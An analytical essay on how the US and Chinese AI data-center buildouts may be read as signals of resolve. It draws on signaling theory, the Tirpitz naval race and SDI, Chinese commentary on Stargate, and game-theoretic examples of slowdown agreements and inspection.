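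An index depends on the observer's belief, which may be wrong. If a government learns which evidence its rival trusts, it can try to manufacture that evidence. A government may also unintentionally reveal something it would rather hide. Sechser gives the example of American efforts to protect soldiers and shield the public from the burdens of war, which adversaries can take as indices that the United States is not very motivated to win. In 2011, President Obama ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, which left Muammar Qaddafi with little doubt that American resolve was limited.

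Cooling units and water vapor are good indices of computing capacity, because it would be expensive to install and run cooling equipment for no reason. But they reveal little about resolve, since a company that only wanted to serve customers would need the same equipment. The US government's refusal in November 2025 to guarantee OpenAI's debts may be a better index of what it is willing to risk, because the decision concerned its own money and wasn't addressed to Beijing. Even the refusal is ambiguous, since a government determined to race could have made the same decision.

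States nevertheless rely on cheap signals regularly. Jervis pointed out that John F. Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961 cost little and barely improved the American military position. Quek attributes part of their effect to reducible costs, since Kennedy also asked for fallout shelters and a civil defense program. The historian John Lewis Gaddis judged that the response was more than Nikita Khrushchev had expected.

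### Deterrence or a spiral

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasts two models of how states react when others arm. In the deterrence model, wars start when an aggressive state underestimates a defender's resolve, so the defender should arm and stand firm because concessions invite further demands. The 1930s are the usual example. In the spiral model, both states may mainly want security. Each arms to protect itself, sees the other's arms as hostile and responds with more. Each also assumes its peaceful intentions are obvious, so it takes the other's response as proof of aggression. Many accounts of the years before 1914 follow this pattern.

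In both models, the rival can believe the signal. The models differ in what the rival does next, which depends on what it wants. Firmness can stop a state looking for an easy gain but will frighten one worried about its safety. Aggressive and frightened states both arm, so the builder can't easily tell which kind of rival it faces by watching for a military response.

In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, mobilizing a small part of an army made a country seem aggressive, but withdrawing even a large part did not make it seem conciliatory. If governments judge AI development in the same way, a modest expansion could alarm a rival, while a large cut would do little to reassure it.

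Threats can also make the target more determined, which Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) call provocation in *Coercion and Provocation*. They explain it by reputation and honor, since a state that gives way under pressure may look weak to others. They also consider whether something else made the target more resolved in some apparent cases of provocation. A data center is less insulting than a bombing raid, but a leader who presents it as a way to dominate China gives Chinese leaders a reason to show that they can't be intimidated.

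### Tirpitz's fleet

Alfred von Tirpitz took charge of Germany's naval office in 1897 and set out to build a fleet that would force Britain to treat Germany with more respect. The reasoning, laid out in the memorandum that accompanied the Navy Law of 1900, became known as the risk theory. The German fleet could be weaker than the Royal Navy as long as it was strong enough that Britain, even in victory, would lose too many ships to remain safe from other naval powers, mainly France and Russia.

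Germany's 1900 Navy Law provided for 38 battleships and for replacing each one when it reached a fixed age. Parliament couldn't easily cut the program afterward, so the fleet was a commitment as well as a large sunk cost. Admiral Tirpitz expected a dangerous period while Britain could still destroy the fleet, but he expected Britain to be more willing to bargain after that.

British leaders inferred resolve from Germany's naval program, partly for the reason signaling theory gives. In 1902 Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, told the cabinet that the German fleet's composition pointed to a possible war with Britain. He argued that armies would decide a war between Germany and its neighbors France and Russia, and that the money Germany spent on ships weakened its army. He took Germany's willingness to make that sacrifice as evidence of what it wanted.

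Britain brought warships home from distant stations instead of becoming more accommodating, and in 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed every earlier one. It also settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Those agreements had other causes too, but they undermined the risk theory, which depended on Britain fearing both countries.

Officials in London disagreed about German intentions. In January 1907 Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote a memorandum arguing that Germany might be aiming for supremacy or drifting toward it without a plan. He thought the danger to Britain was the same in either case, so his view depended only on what Germany's fleet would be able to do, not on Germany's resolve. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as head of the Foreign Office, replied that Crowe was too suspicious and that much of Germany's behavior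 was the clumsiness of a new great power.

The British alarm of 1909 was about how many battleships Germany could build. Germany had amended its naval law the year before to start four large ships a year, and the Admiralty received reports that German shipyards were ordering materials ahead of schedule. In March 1909, ministers warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, the new type of battleship, by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty wanted to start six British ships that year, while David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill argued for four. The cabinet agreed to four immediately and four more if necessary. The opposition campaigned for all eight, and in July the government ordered the second four, citing Italian and Austrian shipbuilding as well.

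Germany turned out to have nine dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. Some of its preparations had been real, but they had not produced the ships that Britain had feared. By then Britain had built most of the ships it ordered in response. That same year Churchill, who was in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would start building two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing program. Germany soon slowed its naval construction and gave priority to its army.

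Tirpitz had assumed that Britain would eventually find the contest too expensive. But Britain was an island that imported much of its food, so control of the sea was close to a matter of survival. As in Slantchev's model, the rival with the most at stake gave the largest response. A country that cared less about the sea might have yielded, so the case doesn't show that a fleet can never deter anyone.

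### The Strategic Defense Initiative

President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on defenses against nuclear missiles, including weapons in space, in March 1983. SDI resembles AI more than Tirpitz's battleships do in one respect, because nobody knew what the technology would be able to do. The United States spent about $30 billion on it over ten years and never deployed the system.

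American officials disagreed about what the program was for. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser later that year, hoped to trade it for cuts in Soviet missiles. Reagan believed in the defense and refused to give it up. A Soviet analyst trying to judge American resolve from the program would have found evidence that it was a bargaining chip and evidence that it was a sincere goal.

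The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said within days that the United States was trying to disarm his country. In private, Soviet experts spent much of their effort studying whether the defense would work. A group led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov concluded that the Soviet Union could defeat it with much cheaper measures, such as decoys and attacks on satellites. Soviet weapons designers saw an opportunity, and in July 1985 the leadership approved a large package of missile defense and space projects. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, studied the papers of Vitaly Katayev, who had worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee. The papers indicate that many of the projects were older than SDI.

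Notes taken by Anatoly Chernyaev, an aide to Mikhail Gorbachev, record Gorbachev's fear of an arms race and his suspicion of American motives. In March 1986, Gorbachev wondered aloud whether the Soviet Union should stop being afraid of SDI, since the Americans were counting on that fear to exhaust the country. In October, a week before he met Reagan at Reykjavik, he warned his colleagues that without compromises they would be drawn into an arms race and lose it.

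At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and the two leaders signed the treaty that December.

Reagan's refusal to limit SDI showed his resolve very clearly, but it prevented the larger deal at Reykjavik. The missile treaty came after Soviet leaders had decided they could tolerate the program. People who credit SDI with forcing Soviet concessions can point to Gorbachev's warning in October, when he feared an expensive competition because his economy was already under strain. But that warning concerned the arms race in general.

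### What carries over to data centers

Each program led the rival to ask different questions, partly because of who paid and what the assets were good for.

| | German battle fleet | SDI | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The state | The state | Mostly companies in the United States; companies and the state in China |
| Value apart from the rivalry | Very little | Some useful research | Income from customers |
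| Working life | 20 to 25 years | Never deployed | About six years for chips, 20 for buildings |
| Main uncertainty for the rival | How fast Germany was building, and why | Whether the defense would work | What the chips are doing |

Selborne could draw conclusions from what Germany gave up because the same government paid for its ships and its army. Amazon's data centers don't take money from the American military. His reasoning therefore works poorly for most American construction and somewhat better for China's draft plan, which the state would finance. Crowe's reasoning applies equally to both, because a government that worries about what the chips could do has the same reason to worry whether a company or a ministry owns them. Private ownership thus makes a buildout less convincing as a signal of resolve, but has less effect on how provocative it is.

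Commercial value affects how long a buildup will last. Germany had to choose between spending on its navy and spending on its army, and after 1912 it favored the army. A profitable data center doesn't force that choice on a government, so a rival can't expect the cost to make the builder give up. However, disappointing revenue could halt construction, which was never a risk for a battleship program.

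Short asset lives make old spending less informative, but they also limit the damage from a mistake. A government that overreacted in 1909 was left with ships that would serve for two decades, whereas excess chips bought in a panic would be mostly outdated within six years. But a government buying chips would also have less time to check whether its fears were justified. Britain needed three years to learn that the German fleet was smaller than it feared, and a large AI campus can be built and operating in less than three years.

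The military purpose of data centers is uncertain, as SDI's was, whereas the purpose of battleships was clear in 1909. The Soviet response to SDI suggests that a rival may look for a cheaper answer than copying, which in AI could mean getting similar models from fewer chips. A rival that built few data centers might therefore still be competing hard, and American officials could be badly wrong to read the lack of construction as surrender. The uncertainty also leaves observers more room to rely on what they already believe. In the survey by Chubb and colleagues, people who disliked China expected it to show resolve, and a data center would give them little reason to change their minds.

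## How governments have read each other's buildouts

Historians know how Lord Selborne interpreted the German fleet because they can read what he told the cabinet. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published comparable papers about AI data centers. Outsiders must infer how each government interprets the other's buildout from official statements, what well-connected experts write and what the government builds next.

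### What each reading would look like

| Reading of a buildout | What would support it | What is easy to mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve | Plans that assume the builder will keep going whatever the rival does | Alarm meant for an audience at home |
| Bluff | Plans that assume the builder would slow down if challenged | Doubts about whether the builder has enough money or electricity |
| Reason to build faster | New targets that the rival justifies by pointing to the buildout | Construction the rival had already planned or wanted for other reasons |

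A government can hold more than one of these views. For example, it may speed up because it is convinced that the other side won't stop. A critic who writes that a company can't pay for its data centers doubts its ability rather than its resolve, so "bluff" may be the wrong word for that claim. Even a fully determined state can run out of money or electricity.

Official plans and leaders' speeches are the best evidence of how a government reads a rival's buildout, because budgets and careers depend on them, but governments leave out motives they would rather hide. Experts at think tanks with government ties talk to officials and can write more freely, but their views are their own. Chinese state media publish what the Communist Party is content for readers to believe, and they write their English pages for foreigners. Social media posts are weak evidence of what any leader thinks.

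### Chinese reactions to Stargate in early 2025

At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's regular press conference on January 22, 2025, the day after Trump announced Stargate, reporters asked about tariffs, TikTok and the Panama Canal. Nobody asked about Stargate, and the spokesperson, Mao Ning, didn't bring it up. At the ministry's January 14 press conference, her colleague Guo Jiakun had accused the United States of abusing export controls "to maliciously suppress China". The ministry clearly minded the controls more, at least in public, but it also had better grounds to protest rules aimed at China than data centers in Texas.

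Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily, covered Stargate in two languages on January 23. Its English article, *US’ $500 billion AI infrastructure investment to intensify global competition* (2025), cited analysts who thought the Trump administration had the "determination to consolidate and expand" the American lead. One of them was Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He expected Washington to treat the next three to five years as a window for widening the gap with China.

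*Trump Announces $500 Billion AI Investment Plan* (Ni Hao, 2025), written in Chinese, relied mostly on American news reports and stressed the obstacles to the plan. Ni noted that SoftBank had 3.8 trillion yen in cash and similar assets, about $24 billion, or 5 percent of the sum announced. Ni also recalled that in 2017 Trump and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn had promised a $10 billion factory in Wisconsin with 13,000 jobs. By 2021 Foxconn had cut that to $672 million and fewer than 1,500 jobs.

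Two articles are too few to show that the paper tells foreign and Chinese readers different things. Still, someone who read only the English article would have overestimated how impressed the paper was.

The analysts who saw determination based that judgment on more than the price. Those in the English article pointed to a series of moves, including Trump's decision the day before to repeal President Biden's order on AI risks. Ni quoted a securities analyst, Chen Xing, who judged Trump by his first term, when his technology policies had gone well beyond his campaign promises. The repeal and Trump's record are evidence about the government itself, whereas most of the $500 billion was not the government's money.

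Two weeks later, Zhu Shuai (2025) noted in *Whether the United States Can Open the "Stargate" Is Uncertain* that discussion of the project had suddenly cooled after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost very little to train. Zhu, who works in technology, accepted that Washington wanted to strengthen its lead and write the world's technical standards, and he expected tighter export controls to follow. He was much less sure that the $500 billion that was supposed to prove those intentions would arrive, and cited Elon Musk's doubts.

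### How Chinese doubts changed by late 2026

Li Zheng wrote in *Stargate's Deadlock Can Only Be Solved by Cooperation* (May 2025) that the project was in trouble and blamed Trump's tariffs. Li is a deputy director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with close ties to the state. He said tariffs had raised the cost of building data centers by 5 to 15 percent and made investors unsure about future conditions.

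Li's other argument matters more for signaling. In nuclear and space technology, he wrote, the goal and the technical route were clear, so the country that spent the most tended to stay ahead. He argued that AI's technical route had changed several times within a few years and that DeepSeek had found a cheaper one, so heavy spending no longer guaranteed a lead. If Chinese leaders agree, American data centers might not affect them in any of the three ways in the table. They could believe that the United States would never slow down and still see no need to yield or to match its spending.

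A year later, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University gave a more respectful account in *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University. Lu described an American "model-centered road" that concentrates money and computing power on improving the most capable models. He thought this approach could produce breakthroughs quickly but would be hard to redirect if the main technique stopped working.

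Lu also wrote that a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure used Stargate as its main instrument, but Biden signed that order a week before Trump announced Stargate. Lu thus treated the actions of two opposing presidents and a group of private companies as one national strategy. Chinese military analysts who discussed AlphaGo treated Google DeepMind similarly, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. A private buildout can evidently influence how Chinese experts see the American state, even when the state had little to do with it.

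By September 2026, Chinese commentators were discussing the American backlash against data centers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned on September 8 that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter, and even the enormous American defense budget would not protect the country. The Phoenix AI Research Institute, part of the Chinese news site ifeng, thought he was addressing Americans who were blocking data centers. It concluded that Washington could no longer hide its anxiety, and contrasted the American disputes with China's calm construction in its thinly populated north and northwest. Bessent may have wanted voters to see what was at stake, but his warning also showed Chinese readers that those voters might stop the buildout.

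A Global Times editorial after the November elections compared Chinese and American data center construction in detail. It discussed an online joke that American companies would soon have to send their data to China for processing. People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, republished it as *'US data, computing in China' is more than just a tongue-in-cheek phrase* (2026). According to the editorial's estimates, a 100-megawatt data center takes about 12 months to build in China and generally more than three years in the United States. Construction costs $5.5 to $6.5 million per megawatt in China and $8 to $12 million in the United States. The editors didn't mention that Huawei's chips do less computing with the same power, which cancels much of that saving.

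Two of their main points concerned what the United States can do, and two concerned what its voters or its government want.

| Point in the editorial | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Power grids are falling behind demand | American ability |
| Data centers are slow and expensive to build | American ability |
| More local restrictions may follow the elections | Voters' willingness to build |
| Washington keeps adding export controls and investment reviews | The government's will to compete, which the editors consider strong |

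The editors saw no sign that Washington wanted to stop competing. They complained that it had turned chips, computing power and data into weapons. They acknowledged that American companies were still investing heavily, but criticized how slowly the money turned into working capacity.

Chinese internet users were ruder. Yew describes a poster, styled as Mao-era propaganda, that condemned the "Great AI Bubble" and blamed Trump and a "Gang of Four" made up of Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. A fake news report on the messaging service WeChat claimed the Democrats had declared that data centers were for computing, not speculation, a parody of Xi Jinping's slogan about housing. On X, the commentator Cui Mao imagined Silicon Valley organizing "communes of 10,000 GPUs", a reference to the people's communes of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign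 of 1958.

The Great Leap Forward failed because its leaders were far too committed to their targets, so these jokes imply that Trump has too much resolve and too little judgment, not that he is bluffing. The jokes are also partly about China, since they borrow its political language. Because mainland China blocks X, Cui Mao's post may have had more readers abroad than at home.

Chinese leaders have revealed less of their thinking than any of these commentators. Asked about an AI race between the two countries, Mao Ning replied that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript of June 5, 2026. Xi called for openness, awareness of risks and better global governance in a July speech, which the ministry summarized at its press conference of July 17, 2026. Neither statement indicates whether Beijing thinks the United States would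 slow down if China did.

### Did Stargate make China build faster?

Several outside reports in January 2025 described Chinese programs as answers to Stargate. *China is Keeping a Close Eye on the Stargate Project*, by López, said China's response was already under way and cited at least 250 advanced data centers and other computing facilities finished or under construction in China. But that count dates from June 2024, seven months before Stargate was announced. López also quoted analysts at CMB, a Chinese bank, who expected China to invest much more "in response to US AI dominance". If they were right, China should have made new commitments after the announcement.

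| Date | Event | Purpose, as participants or reporters described it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | China starts "East Data, West Computing" | Coordinating regions and linking computing to power supply |
| May 2024 | Third phase of the national chip fund | Building up Chinese chip companies |
| Mid-January 2025 | National AI fund | Buying stakes in AI companies |
| January 21, 2025 | *Trump announces Stargate* | *Keeping the American lead* |
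| Late January 2025 | Bank of China offers 1 trillion yuan in finance for AI | Supporting the AI industry; the press compares it to Stargate |
| February 2025 | Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion over three years | Expanding its cloud and AI business |
| June 2026 | Draft five-year data center plan | Challenging the United States with mostly Chinese technology |
| July 2026 | Forecast of 4 trillion yuan for computing networks by 2030 | Expanding domestic demand and steadying growth |

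The national AI fund can't have been a response to the Stargate announcement, because China launched it days earlier (Struta, 2025). Bank of China's plan came afterward, and TechPowerUp's *The Empire Strikes Back* (2025) presented it on January 26 as a rival to Stargate. But five days is very little time for a state-owned bank to design a five-year lending program. The bank had probably done most of the planning already, though it may have hurried its announcement.

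The best evidence of acceleration comes from two official forecasts. In January 2025, Chinese officials expected about 2 trillion yuan of investment in data infrastructure over five years. In July 2026, they expected 4 trillion yuan for computing networks alone. The forecasts cover different years and kinds of equipment, so they don't show that spending plans exactly doubled, but they do suggest that officials came to expect considerably more construction. Many causes could have contributed to that change over a year and a half.

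A comparison around January 21 also misses any earlier reaction. A report of a $100 billion Stargate plan appeared in March 2024, and Struta notes that the five largest American cloud companies raised their capital spending by 48 percent that year, to more than $231 billion. A Chinese planner worried about American capacity had good reason to act before Trump's announcement. The dates can therefore show that the announcement itself had little immediate effect, but not whether the wider American buildout influenced Chinese plans.

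*Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes the week that began on January 13 with a sweeping American rule on AI technology exports and ended on January 20 with the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. Trump announced Stargate the next day. Any change in Chinese plans that spring could be a reaction to the export rule, DeepSeek's success, Stargate or all three.

Export controls are the best documented of these causes. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that two waves of controls, one in Trump's first term and one in 2022 and 2023, had "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese leadership. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but the controls made it an urgent priority. By 2025, Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China, where Nvidia once held at least 90 percent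 of the market. In its latest Five-Year Plan, Beijing calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls.

China's draft data center plan of 2026 fits this explanation well. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 80 percent of the technology would have to be Chinese. A government that mainly wanted to match American computing power as soon as possible would use every Nvidia chip it could get. Requiring weaker Chinese chips makes sense if Beijing expects Washington to keep restricting the supply and is willing to accept less computing power for some years to become independent.

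DeepSeek's success could have raised or lowered spending on data centers. It suggested that a company could train a strong model with fewer chips, which weakened the case for enormous data centers. But cheap models also attract users, and serving those users takes computing power. Asia Times reports that Chinese companies shifted their focus from training large models to running them for customers, and that the government's "AI+" program, which promotes AI throughout the economy, reflects this change. Alibaba announced its spending five weeks after DeepSeek released R1. It sells computing to the kind of companies that were now eager to use cheap models, so it had a commercial reason to expand whatever the United States did.

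Domestic economic policy explains much of the rest. The 4 trillion yuan is part of the program of six infrastructure networks. Xinhua reports that Beijing expects to spend more than that, about 5 trillion yuan, on underground pipes for gas, water and heating, which are hard to see as a response to OpenAI. Xinhua's article does not mention the United States or a race, and China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) calls the network a cornerstone of the country's future infrastructure.

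American data centers may have influenced Beijing even though Chinese officials haven't mentioned them. Beijing says publicly that AI should not be a contest, so it would be unlikely to announce that it was building to win one. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Beijing hoped to use the draft plan to challenge the United States in an intensifying AI race.

Qi Haotian, a political scientist at Peking University, describes acceleration more openly in the Tsinghua collection. When one side deploys a new military use of AI, he writes, the other often feels pressure to invest as much or more. Both governments say they want to avoid an arms race, but neither is willing to look weak. Qi thinks this is worse than Jervis's spiral. In that spiral each side may only want security, but here both hope technology will shift the balance in their favor. Qi is writing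 about weapons, so his argument extends to data centers only if Chinese planners treat them as military capacity.

The evidence for acceleration is therefore much stronger for export controls than for data centers. This fits the models, since a control directly reduces what China can build. A new American data center leaves China's capacity unchanged unless it uses up scarce chips that China could otherwise have bought.

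### Chinese building as an American argument

Americans who want more data centers often point to China's electricity. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the European Union has installed. OpenAI calls the difference an "electron gap" and has warned that the United States must close it to keep its lead in AI. Musk has predicted that China will eventually have far more computing power than the rest of the world.

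After touring Chinese AI companies in 2025, the analyst Rui Ma told Fortune (2025) that people there considered power for data centers a "solved problem". *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece opposing regulation, claimed that every server farm Americans fail to build in Texas or Virginia is one that China gets to build first.

Electricity is a poor substitute for a count of chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators, the specialized chips that do the computing, and China 4.6 million. The American chips were also more powerful on average. China has enough electricity to run many more chips than it has, so its power plants are mainly useful for forecasting what it could build once it makes enough chips of its own.

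These warnings also concern Chinese capacity and rarely address whether Beijing would refuse to slow down. The people giving them usually have domestic interests at stake. OpenAI's warning came with a request for faster approval of power plants, and Musk builds data centers himself. Companies tell shareholders they are spending to meet demand, and work on Stargate's first site began in June 2024. Companies probably used Chinese power plants more as an argument for permits than as a reason to invest.

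Bessent's statements in 2026 show how hard it would be for Beijing to identify a single American view.

- In April he said he had seen studies suggesting that the United States would have 70 or 80 percent of the world's computing power within a few years, up from more than 50 percent at the time (Miami Herald (2026)).
- In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.
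- In September he warned that if China won, nothing else would matter.
- Around the same time, according to Neil Zhu (2026), in *Whether or Not It Crashes, the Bill Has Your Name on It*, he described Chinese AI as doomed because the government had planned it and would never give up control.

Zhu, a critic of Bessent, is paraphrasing him, so the last remark may have been milder in the original. The four positions are compatible if Bessent believes China can't win unless Americans stop building. That belief would suit an official trying to overcome local opposition, who needs voters to feel both confident and afraid. A Chinese analyst could quote the April remark as evidence of American confidence and the September warning as evidence of panic.

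Idle data centers support the American view that Chinese construction is wasteful. But waste is weak evidence about whether Beijing would keep racing, since the local officials who overbuilt wanted economic growth and promotion. If the central government knowingly kept paying for centers that lost money, that would be better evidence of resolve, and American observers would be wrong to find the losses reassuring. So far Beijing has restricted such projects, which suggests that it cares about returns.

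Zhu himself reads the American buildout as a commitment. He argues that Washington has opened federal land to data centers, sped up permits and taken a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, and that too much of the stock market now depends on a few AI companies for the government to let them fail. In his view, the government chose to get involved but can no longer withdraw. If many Chinese officials agreed, they would expect the United States to keep building even under a president with little interest in racing.

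Zhu overstates how tightly Washington has bound itself. The government refused to guarantee OpenAI's debts in 2025, and it could rescue failing companies while still limiting the training of new models. But if Chinese officials believed that the United States couldn't stop, that belief would affect their policy in the same way whether or not it was true. Zhu's essay is a newsletter post by one writer, and there is no sign that officials in Beijing share his view.

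### France's answer to Stargate

Countries that aren't trying to beat the United States also reacted to Stargate. On February 9, 2025, nineteen days after Trump's announcement, President Emmanuel Macron told French television that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France over the coming years, and he called this the French equivalent of Stargate. The two sums are roughly proportional to population, since France has about a fifth as many people as the United States and the pledges came to a little over a fifth of Stargate's $500 billion. Two days later, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI across the European Union.

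Macron copied Stargate's format as well as its scale, adding up promises from private and foreign investors and presenting the total as a national achievement on the eve of an international AI summit in Paris. One of the largest promises came from the United Arab Emirates, home of the Stargate investor MGX. Investors could hardly have negotiated all of these projects in the nineteen days between the two announcements, so Stargate probably influenced how Macron described the projects more than whether they went ahead.

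France, a US ally, also made a large announcement soon after Stargate, though it had no reason to fear, as Beijing might, that Stargate would be used against it. It wanted investors to see it as a serious place to build, and it didn't want to look left behind. Chinese leaders and companies may have had similar motives in early 2025, so a large Chinese announcement soon after Stargate is weak evidence that the buildout frightened Beijing.

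### Whether China is racing at all

Chan told Congress that China and the United States have different goals for AI, though all three readings assume they share one. He thinks Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. He doesn't think they are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. He describes China as running several races of its own, in cheaper models, wider adoption and robots.

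Chinese sources support much of this. Lu writes that China's strategy documents don't explicitly mention AGI. He calls the Chinese strategy a "general-purpose infrastructure road", in which the state connects computing, data and uses for AI so that many technical approaches can survive. In his account, China still reaches AGI eventually, but through applications and without betting everything on the most capable model. The AI+ program and the plan for a national computing network both fit that description.

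If this view is right, each side is likely to misread the other's construction. American officials would see a Chinese data center meant for hospitals and factories as part of a race toward superintelligence. The United States would also gain less from displaying resolve. In Slantchev's formula, a rival that places a low value on the prize gives up once the other side has spent enough. China might leave the frontier to the United States but keep building data centers for other uses.

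There is considerable evidence on the other side.

Some Chinese companies openly want to go further. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. These companies' ambitions are no better evidence of Beijing's intentions than OpenAI's are of Washington's. But Beijing has more power to stop its companies, so its tolerance of such goals is some evidence of its intentions.

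Chinese laboratories also behave as if the frontier matters to them. Chan puts their best models several months or more behind the American ones, although the laboratories have far less computing power. They have stayed that close partly through real advances in efficiency and partly through distillation, which means training models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic says several Chinese laboratories have done this on a large scale. A company interested only in wide use would also want good, cheap models, but it would have less need to keep up month by month.

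The chip program is harder to interpret because putting AI into every factory and hospital would require a great many chips, and so would an attempt to overtake the United States. Chan compares the program to the Manhattan Project and cites plans to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. (A wafer is a silicon disc that is cut into many chips.) The same uncertainty applies to the gigawatt-scale computing parks described in China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). China Mobile, which is building them, is the country's largest phone company and has an enormous number of customers who might use AI.

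The most serious objection is that China's priorities may reflect its constraints rather than a lack of interest in racing. Alibaba's planned spending works out to about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion on AI in 2025. American controls also keep the best chips out of China's reach. A government that badly wanted to win a race to AGI but couldn't get the chips would also promote efficient models and practical uses, and would have good reason to say it wasn't interested in the race. Chan attributes China's priorities partly to these constraints and partly to policy, and his evidence can't separate the two.

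A larger supply of Chinese chips would help show whether Chinese companies have held back on training because they prefer wide use of AI or because they lack chips. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 of its own. If Chinese companies use most of the new supply to serve customers even when they have enough for much larger training runs, that strengthens the case that they prefer wide use. If they put it into training as soon as they can, scarcity probably explains the earlier restraint. American analysts will have trouble telling which is happening, because satellite images can't show whether chips are training models or serving customers.

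## What the investment does to talks on slowing down

A large buildout could push a rival toward an agreement to slow down, or away from one. The rival might give up hope of outlasting the builder and agree. It might instead decide that the builder would break any promise to slow down, or become so afraid of what the builder would do with a lead that it considers sabotage or an attack.

### Settling with a builder that won't stop

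A rival that expects the builder to run out of money, electricity or political support has good reason to wait. In November 2026 Beijing could hope for any of these, since American voters had just turned against data centers and the companies building them relied more and more on outside investors. Finished data centers make waiting less attractive, because their owners can keep running them cheaply even if construction stops elsewhere.

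But a rival that stops waiting may yield, which leaves the builder no reason to slow down. In the worked example, state B loses 5 by racing against a high-resolve A and gets 0 by yielding, so B yields once it is convinced of A's resolve. A then takes the lead without offering anything.

A mutual slowdown makes more sense when neither side will yield. If B values leading at 60, a race is worth an expected 10 to B and 30 to a high-resolve A. Suppose an agreement to slow down spares both the cost of the race and leaves each an even chance of leading later. It is then worth 30 to B and 50 to A, so both prefer it to racing. A buildout could help bring about this agreement if B had wrongly believed that A would back down first.

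A must then convince B both that it will race if B refuses the agreement and that it will slow down if B accepts. Schelling made this point about threats in general. A man with a gun who says "don't move" gets his way only if the other person believes that standing still is safe. Data centers make A's threat to race more believable, but they also make its promise to slow down less believable.

Asking for talks can also look like weakness. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. State media have an obvious interest in saying so, but if Chinese officials agreed, they were not convinced that the United States was negotiating from strength, despite hundreds of billions of dollars in American data centers.

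### Promises that capacity makes easier to break

Suppose A and B have agreed to slow down, and A considers racing in secret. With low resolve, A values the lead at 30, so an even chance of leading under the agreement is worth 15. If A has no data center, racing costs 20 and cheating successfully is worth 30 − 20 = 10, which is less than 15, so A keeps the agreement. A data center lowers the cost of racing to 10 and raises the value of cheating successfully to 20, so A breaks the agreement.

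Inspection can solve this problem. If B notices the cheating in time, B races too, and a low-resolve A with a data center gets 5 instead of 20. A then keeps its promise as long as B would catch it more than a third of the time. The table gives the chance of detection at which A does equally well by keeping or breaking its promise.

| | A has no data center | A has a data center |
|---|---|---|
| A has low resolve | None needed | 33 percent |
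| A has high resolve | 60 percent | 80 percent |

A builder that has proved its resolve therefore needs closer inspection than one whose resolve is in doubt. A rival can also verify the investment more easily than it can verify a slowdown. It can see a data center in satellite images, but to catch a secret training run it must learn what the chips inside are doing.

Finished data centers also shorten the time a state would need to cheat on an agreement to slow down, because it could move chips from serving customers to training new models. Its rival would have much less time to respond than if the state first had to build capacity for a year or more, which the rival would probably notice.

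### Why proof of resolve doesn't reassure

A rival might trust the builder to keep to an agreed pace and still worry about what the builder would do once it was ahead. Patell and Guest consider an extreme version of this worry. Some people expect very capable AI to give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could use any form of power to get what it wants, indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible, but they point out that the fear alone could be dangerous, since a government might start a war to stop another country from gaining such an advantage.

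A state that wants to reassure such a government is trying to show that it will hold back, which is the opposite of what it signals in Fearon's game. Suppose leading is worth 50 to A if A is restrained, and 100 if A is aggressive and would also use the lead to dominate B. If B attacks before A takes the lead, A gets nothing. A restrained A would spend up to 50 on a signal that prevented the attack, but an aggressive A would spend up to 100, so it would match any amount the restrained A was willing to spend.

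Sunk costs could reveal resolve in the earlier example because the resolved type had more to gain, but Patell and Guest find that they are a poor way to reassure because the restrained type has less to gain.

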